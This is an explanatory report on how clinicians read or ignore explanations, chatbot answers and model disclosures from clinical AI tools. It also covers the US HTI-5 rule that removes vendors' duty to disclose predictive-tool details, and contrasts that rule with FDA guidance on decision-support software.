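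Clinicians in 13 of the studies wanted to know which inputs had most influenced a prediction. They were mainly interested in inputs they could change. An anesthetist testing a tool that predicted complications after surgery asked, "What should the blood pressure be to decrease risk, right?" A list showing that the patient's age raised the risk doesn't answer that question. Even a list of changeable inputs can't answer it safely, because an input can influence the prediction without causing the complication. Clinicians in three of the studies asked for causes instead of statistical associations.

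Experience with Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis model, shows how a lack of model-level information can affect care. A nurse whose job was to warn emergency physicians about high-risk patients said that physicians often didn't want to treat someone whose vital signs were stable. The nurse thought they didn't understand that the tool was meant to identify patients before they became unstable. A physician who thinks the alert describes the patient's current condition will think it is wrong if the patient is still stable. One sentence about the tool's purpose could correct this misunderstanding, and staff would need to learn it only once.

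Parsons and colleagues also suggest that a tool may be useful even when clinicians reject its output. Clinicians described responding to a disagreement by going back to the patient's records, ordering tests, consulting colleagues or monitoring the patient more closely. Some of them were describing tools in everyday use. A senior doctor in Singapore said that when a diabetes tool's suggestions differed from their own plan, they looked into parts of the patient's history that the tool couldn't access. This would look like a failure in a log that recorded only whether the doctor followed the advice. However, the interviews can't show how often such checks uncovered a mistake and how often they only took up time.

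### Chat, dashboard and voice

Language models can give several kinds of information in one answer, and clinicians decide which parts to read. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 US clinicians use a chatbot while working through two complicated cases drawn from real patients. Both patients had received transplants and needed treatment for serious infections.

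In 86% of encounters, clinicians used the chatbot to look up facts such as doses and contraindications, although the cases called for difficult judgments about treatment. They gave it detailed patient information in 82% of encounters but only scanned its answer in 70%. One clinician who had already settled on an antibiotic plan asked about the dose, stopped reading at the dosing information, and skipped the reasoning and the alternative treatments. These percentages come from at most 24 encounters, since each clinician worked on two cases.

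Clinicians engaged more closely with the chatbot's answers when the researchers changed the task. Five of the 12 had to write a note to a specialist, summarizing the case and asking a question, and then use it as the prompt. They checked whether the chatbot had identified the main problem and criticized the order of its recommendations. Doctors write such notes all the time and know what a good reply looks like. But these five were different people from the seven who had typed whatever they liked, so the note may not be the only reason they engaged more closely.

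The five also looked at 14 designs for a dashboard that compared treatments. They preferred tables, cards and scores that let them see everything at once. They disliked designs that hid information behind layers, and one said, "If I have to zoom in and out, I'm already annoyed". This is a problem for the layered labels that the Dutch clinicians and AI experts suggested. Layers may suit a clinician who is reading about a tool, but many clinicians may read only the first one while caring for a patient.

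Several clinicians rejected percentages that expressed the AI's confidence. "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence," one said. Yet the design that attracted the most positive reactions gave each antibiotic a numerical score. Doctors can use scores to choose between two antibiotics, but are left wondering whether 63% confidence is high enough. Clinicians may therefore object less to numbers in general than to numbers that don't help them choose.

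The study did not test a voice tool, but the clinicians discussed the idea in interviews. They thought software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes could be useful. Spoken advice appealed to them less, because a listener can't skim it or easily turn to a laboratory result halfway through.

### Where physicians look

Eye tracking records attention more directly than interviews do. In an eye-tracking experiment at Imperial College London, intensive care physicians worked in a simulated hospital room, where a mannequin stood in for patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw the AI's recommended doses, and chose again. The screen also showed four explanations of the recommendation, including which inputs mattered most and the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. Each physician treated six simulated patients, and the AI recommended a dangerously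 high or low dose for two of them.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 38 physicians in the study said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

The explanations don't seem to have been what alerted physicians to unsafe advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*. They looked at the AI screen 37% more when its advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was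 safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. They didn't look more at the patient's chart or monitor when the advice was unsafe.

The most likely reason is that the physicians had already chosen a dose. The unsafe recommendations were extreme, so physicians could spot them just by comparing them with their own dose. More physicians might have consulted the explanations if the errors had been subtler.

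Physicians nonetheless rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average. For each of the four explanations, the rating did not correlate with how much physicians had looked at it. If a hospital had asked these physicians which explanation to keep, their answers would not have shown which ones they had read.

Clinicians used explanations more in tasks where the evidence was an image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's diagnosis and later with both a diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists look for and marked where it appeared in the image. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them saw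 the explanations in the second round, so having seen the images before may have helped a little.

The dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw explanations. Looking longer could mean careful checking or confusion, and eye-tracking data don't show which.

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation that directs attention to the evidence instead of arguing for the AI's answer. The 56 participants, from medical students to senior physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong about six of them. Half the participants had a "View evidence" button that opened a card saying where on the X-ray to look and what signs to look for.

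| When the AI was wrong | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Accepted the AI's answer without any recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Participants with the button compared the AI's answer with the X-ray more often, which a good explanation should encourage. But they still accepted more than 40% of the AI's wrong answers, and the researchers don't claim that the button improved diagnosis. The researchers also counted opening the card together with other checks, such as zooming in on the X-ray, so their results don't show how often participants used the button.

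### What software logs record

Hospitals could measure what information clinicians use in everyday care through electronic health record logs, which show what staff open and when. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs to Identify Physician Actions*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) set out to track from these logs when primary care physicians opened alerts in their inboxes and what they did next. The same method should work for tracking when clinicians open an AI tool's explanation or label and what they do afterward.

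However, there appear to be no published logs of how often clinicians open the explanations, model labels or citations in AI answers. The closest evidence on citations is what doctors say. OpenEvidence is a free chatbot that answers medical questions and cites its sources. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, about 65% of US doctors used it in a single month. Most of the doctors NBC News asked said they click on the sources only when they get an unexpected answer. Doctors have little reason to understate how carefully they check, so the true rate is probably no higher than they say.

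A large academic hospital put the results of a genetic research program into its patients' health records, where clinicians could have used them in treatment. *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement* reports that clinicians viewed only 1% of the results. Although this example is from outside AI, it suggests how rarely clinicians might view information that nobody requested. A model label is similarly present in the software whether or not a clinician has a question about it. But a clinician may need to read a label only once, whereas each genetic result concerns a different patient.

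*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) analyzes more than 80,000 requests to Scout, a tool that searches and summarizes patients' records. About 40% asked for a summary or timeline, and another 14.5% asked for a clinical document such as a discharge summary. This is strong evidence of demand for information synthesis in everyday work. It doesn't show that users prefer synthesis to recommendations, because Scout was designed for synthesis.

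### Why opening rates can mislead

In an invented example, a doctor gets 1,000 answers from a chatbot, of which 50 are wrong. The doctor opens the sources for only the 40 answers that seem odd, and 25 of those are wrong. Checking just 4% of the answers gives the doctor a chance to catch half of the errors, but a manager who saw only the 4% figure in a log might conclude that the citations were a waste of space.

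Checking only what seems odd can also miss errors. In the example, the doctor never opened the sources for the other 25 wrong answers because they looked normal. Citations might even make such answers more convincing. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that people often treat the presence of a citation as proof, and that many citations lead to a whole paper or web page, which a busy professional may not have time to search. It recommends showing the exact passage that supports each claim. A doctor could then check the claim without opening anything, and the log would not record the check.

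Heavy use isn't good evidence of benefit either. Specialists in the 2026 sepsis experiment used the AI's recommendations, but they moved towards the poor ones about as readily as the good ones. Clinicians may also read selectively. One who tried the chatbot described looking only for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". A doctor who reads this way can be reassured about a mistaken plan if the chatbot makes the same mistake or the doctor stops reading before the warning.

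## Who should receive model details: clinicians, hospitals or regulators

A doctor may be happy not to see model details if someone else has checked the tool, but whoever checks it needs them. Since January 2025, a US rule has required vendors of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. Vendors must also manage the tools' risks. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the certification of health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, and nearly all of them use it.

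In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping both duties as part of a larger deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). But it still drops the AI disclosures. The duty to provide them ends on December 28, 2026, according to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), so it is still in force in early December.

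### What readers could do with the 31 facts

The disclosures contain much of the same information as a model label. The table groups them and suggests how two kinds of reader could use each group.

| What vendors disclose | What a hospital committee could do | What a clinician treating a patient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Look for conflicts of interest | Very little |
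| Intended use and patients | Decide which departments should have the tool | Notice that this patient is not one of them |
| Known risks and limits | Write warnings and plan training | Discount the advice in certain cases |
| Training data | Compare it with the hospital's own patients | Discount the advice for an unusual patient |
| Validation and performance | Reject the tool or ask for a local test | Judge how far to trust an alarm, if the figures suit the department |
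| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Hold the vendor to them | Very little |

Some problems are also much easier for a committee to see. In a letter opposing the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the algorithm used health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so it underestimated how ill they were.

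A doctor looking at one patient's score would have been unlikely to notice this, but a committee that read "predicts future costs" on a disclosure could have asked whether cost was a sensible measure of need. The same question applies to a transfusion model that learns who received blood instead of who needed it.

### The argument for removal

ONC's main argument in the proposal comes down to three steps:

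1. Clinicians seldom consult the disclosures.
2. Information that nobody consults doesn't improve care.
3. The duty to disclose is therefore a cost without a benefit.

ONC added that the disclosure duty was unfair to vendors of certified records, because other technology companies selling similar AI tools didn't have to disclose anything. It also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The California Department of Justice replied that an executive order doesn't excuse an agency from justifying its decision.

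### Do people read the disclosures?

Clinicians probably wouldn't look at model details often at the bedside, judging by how rarely they opened the genetic results in their patients' records. Even the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 health information specialists and opposed ONC's proposal, accepts that physicians may not always look. AMIA's reply to ONC, *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), doesn't depend on whether they do.

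However, ONC had thin evidence that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the disclosures. It relied on a letter from the EHR Association, whose members sell health-record software and have to comply with the rule. The EHR Association (2026) later said it was pleased that the final rule adopted several recommendations that it and others had made. Vendors may well know how clinicians use their software, but they also have a stake in what the rule requires.

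ONC also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a disclosure. But without published usage logs, there would be no such evidence even if people were reading the disclosures. AMIA asked what literature review or evaluation ONC had based its conclusion on. An obvious first step would have been to ask vendors for usage logs and hospitals for examples of decisions that the disclosures had changed.

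AMIA says the disclosures mainly serve health systems that are evaluating AI tools. According to its letter, health systems request and review this kind of information from current and prospective vendors. Clinicians may then receive it from reviewers as training or advice on how to use a tool. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the issue opposed removing the disclosures, and that some also said health systems were the main readers.

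The California Department of Justice reports that about 90% of more than 150 respondents to a 2025 Coalition for Health AI survey rated transparency about AI as important, and that the coalition introduced its model cards in 36 health systems. The survey covered the coalition's members, who included technology companies and were presumably more interested in the subject than a typical hospital. The 36 health systems are better evidence of demand because they did more than answer a questionnaire. Still, neither figure shows how many people read a card or did anything differently afterwards.

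### Can unread information improve care?

The second step of the argument fails if one person can read the disclosures on behalf of many. Suppose four people on a hospital committee read the disclosures for a sepsis tool, learn that its developers never tested it in intensive care, and switch it off there. Every intensive care patient then avoids alarms that were never tested in that setting, even though none of the hospital's 500 doctors opens the disclosures and a log of bedside use would show no one reading them.

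Disclosure could also improve how vendors validate their tools, because a vendor that must tell every customer how it validated a tool has a reason to do it properly, even if few customers check. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

AMIA also points out that its physician members have repeatedly said they wouldn't trust an AI tool without at least the opportunity to assess how its developers trained it. Similarly, the senior surgeon in the trauma experiment asked whose recommendations the AI was using.

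Building trust is a weaker reason to keep the disclosures than allowing hospital review. Trust helps patients only when the tool is trustworthy, and a label that nobody reads can make a bad tool look trustworthy. Disclosure is useful if at least a few capable people read the details and can act on what they find, so the argument about trust depends on the argument about hospital review.

### A year is a short test

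When ONC created the disclosures, it estimated that they would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose models that detected more cases. By December 2025, it had found no published research showing that hospitals were evaluating or using AI better, and it concluded that the expected benefits weren't appearing.

But vendors had until December 31, 2024 to update their software, so ONC was judging a ten-year forecast after less than one year. In that time, a hospital would have had to read the disclosures, reject or replace a tool, and treat enough patients for a difference to show, and then researchers would have had to study the change and publish their results. AMIA called the proposal premature for this reason. When the final rule came out, vendors had still been disclosing for only about 22 months.

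Defenders of the rule also lack the evidence to be confident. AMIA itself says there is too little evidence to determine how well the disclosures work, and the $3 billion was only a forecast. Because the benefits are unknown, whether to keep the rule depends largely on what it costs.

### What removal saves, and who pays

The federal health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). That figure covers the whole rule, which removes or revises 21 certification criteria, so it isn't the cost of the AI disclosures.

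AMIA points out that vendors have already done the work of meeting the new requirements. Money already spent is no reason to keep the rule, but removing it would save only the cost of updating existing disclosures and preparing them for new tools. That cost could still be a real burden for a small company with its first product.

Some of the work will also move to hospitals. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. A hospital can find this in a vendor's disclosure. Without one, every hospital that uses the tool has to ask the vendor. A vendor usually has many customers, so this duplicates work. As a hypothetical example, if 300 hospitals each spend ten hours getting answers that the vendor could have written down in 100 hours,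 the hospitals spend 3,000 hours to save the vendor 100.

Hospitals also can't count on vendors for answers. The California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They also said vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but hadn't checked whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began before the disclosures existed, so it doesn't show whether they helped.

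The complaint about unfairness has some merit. A hospital comparing a sepsis model from its record vendor with one from a start-up would get 31 facts about the first and perhaps only marketing material about the second. ONC says it lacks the authority to impose the same duty on everyone. The California Department of Justice responds that standards for certified software influence the whole industry because so many hospitals and doctors use it. It argues that ONC shouldn't lower those standards to match the least regulated companies. The hospital can at least ask other vendors for the same 31 facts.

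Disclosures can also be hard to use or false. The California Department of Justice mentions a health care AI company that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. The department argues that if clinicians struggle with model cards, ONC should improve the cards. The workshop participants' trouble with one model's documentation suggests there was room for improvement. AMIA suggests putting the information in a standard form in a central or public repository, where hospitals could compare tools without searching several sources.

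### When the FDA expects clinicians to check

The FDA takes almost the opposite approach to information for clinicians, since their ability to review the basis of a recommendation is one of its conditions for exempting software from device regulation. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that vendors meet this condition by providing:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients
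- the inputs it requires, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language summary of the method, such as expert opinion, a statistical model or AI
- a description of the data behind the tool, so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their own patients
- results from validation studies, including any groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely
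- relevant facts about the patient at hand, including missing or unexpected data

The first five can go in the software or in its labeling, the written material that comes with a product. The last belongs in the output itself. A vendor could therefore put information about the model in a document and use the screen for information about the patient, which is close to what most of the surveyed trauma physicians wanted.

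The guidance isn't binding, and vendors can meet the condition in other ways. But much of the list overlaps with the 31 disclosures, so some of the same facts may still be available for tools whose vendors want the exemption.

ONC and the FDA belong to the same federal department, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC issued the final rule partly because clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. The FDA exempts software partly because clinicians can read very similar information. Under the law behind the exemption, the software must be intended to let clinicians check its reasoning, but they need not actually do so. If ONC is right about clinicians' habits, they will give some exempt tools less scrutiny than the exemption seems to rely on.

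### Decisions that leave no time to check

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't qualify for this exemption. The FDA's paired examples show how urgency changes the regulatory treatment of otherwise similar tools.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA would still regulate the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
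| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or in the hospital, so that staff can act at once |

The tools on the left also have to meet the other conditions, one of which concerns how firmly a tool words its advice. Software that gives a list of options can qualify for the exemption, but software that gives one specific output or directive normally can't. The FDA won't enforce this condition where only one option is clinically appropriate. In the sepsis experiment, lists gave doctors no detectable protection from bad advice.

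The FDA's approach makes sense for emergency tools. A team treating a bleeding child can't study a validation report, so someone has to do it beforehand. Device regulation gives the FDA the power to ask for that evidence, although the agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. A regulator can't know whether a tool suits a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital still has to check that itself, even when the FDA has reviewed the tool.

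Less urgent tools are more of a problem. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC, in its final rule, reasoned that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. AMIA argues that the FDA's new guidance narrows the agency's oversight in some areas, which makes ONC's disclosures more important.

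Some harmful tools may fall outside the FDA's authority. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. It led staff to double-book poor and marginalized patients more often than others. Scheduling software doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it probably isn't a medical device, but it can still worsen patients' care.

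### What hospitals will have to do

From December 28, hospitals that want the 31 facts will have to get them from vendors. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in purchase agreements and with every model update. It also advises hospitals to monitor the tools themselves and record how often clinicians override alerts or reverse outputs.

Such records can reveal things that no label would. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about these, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful case to a person. Without the records, nobody outside the program would have known how much depended on the human reviewers.

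A large academic hospital can probably manage this work because it has statisticians and a vendor won't want to lose its business. A small rural hospital may have neither the statisticians nor the leverage. AMIA fears that vendors could start charging extra for features that certification used to guarantee, and that smaller providers might not be able to afford them. Doctors at both hospitals could see the same sepsis alert and assume just as readily that somebody had checked it.
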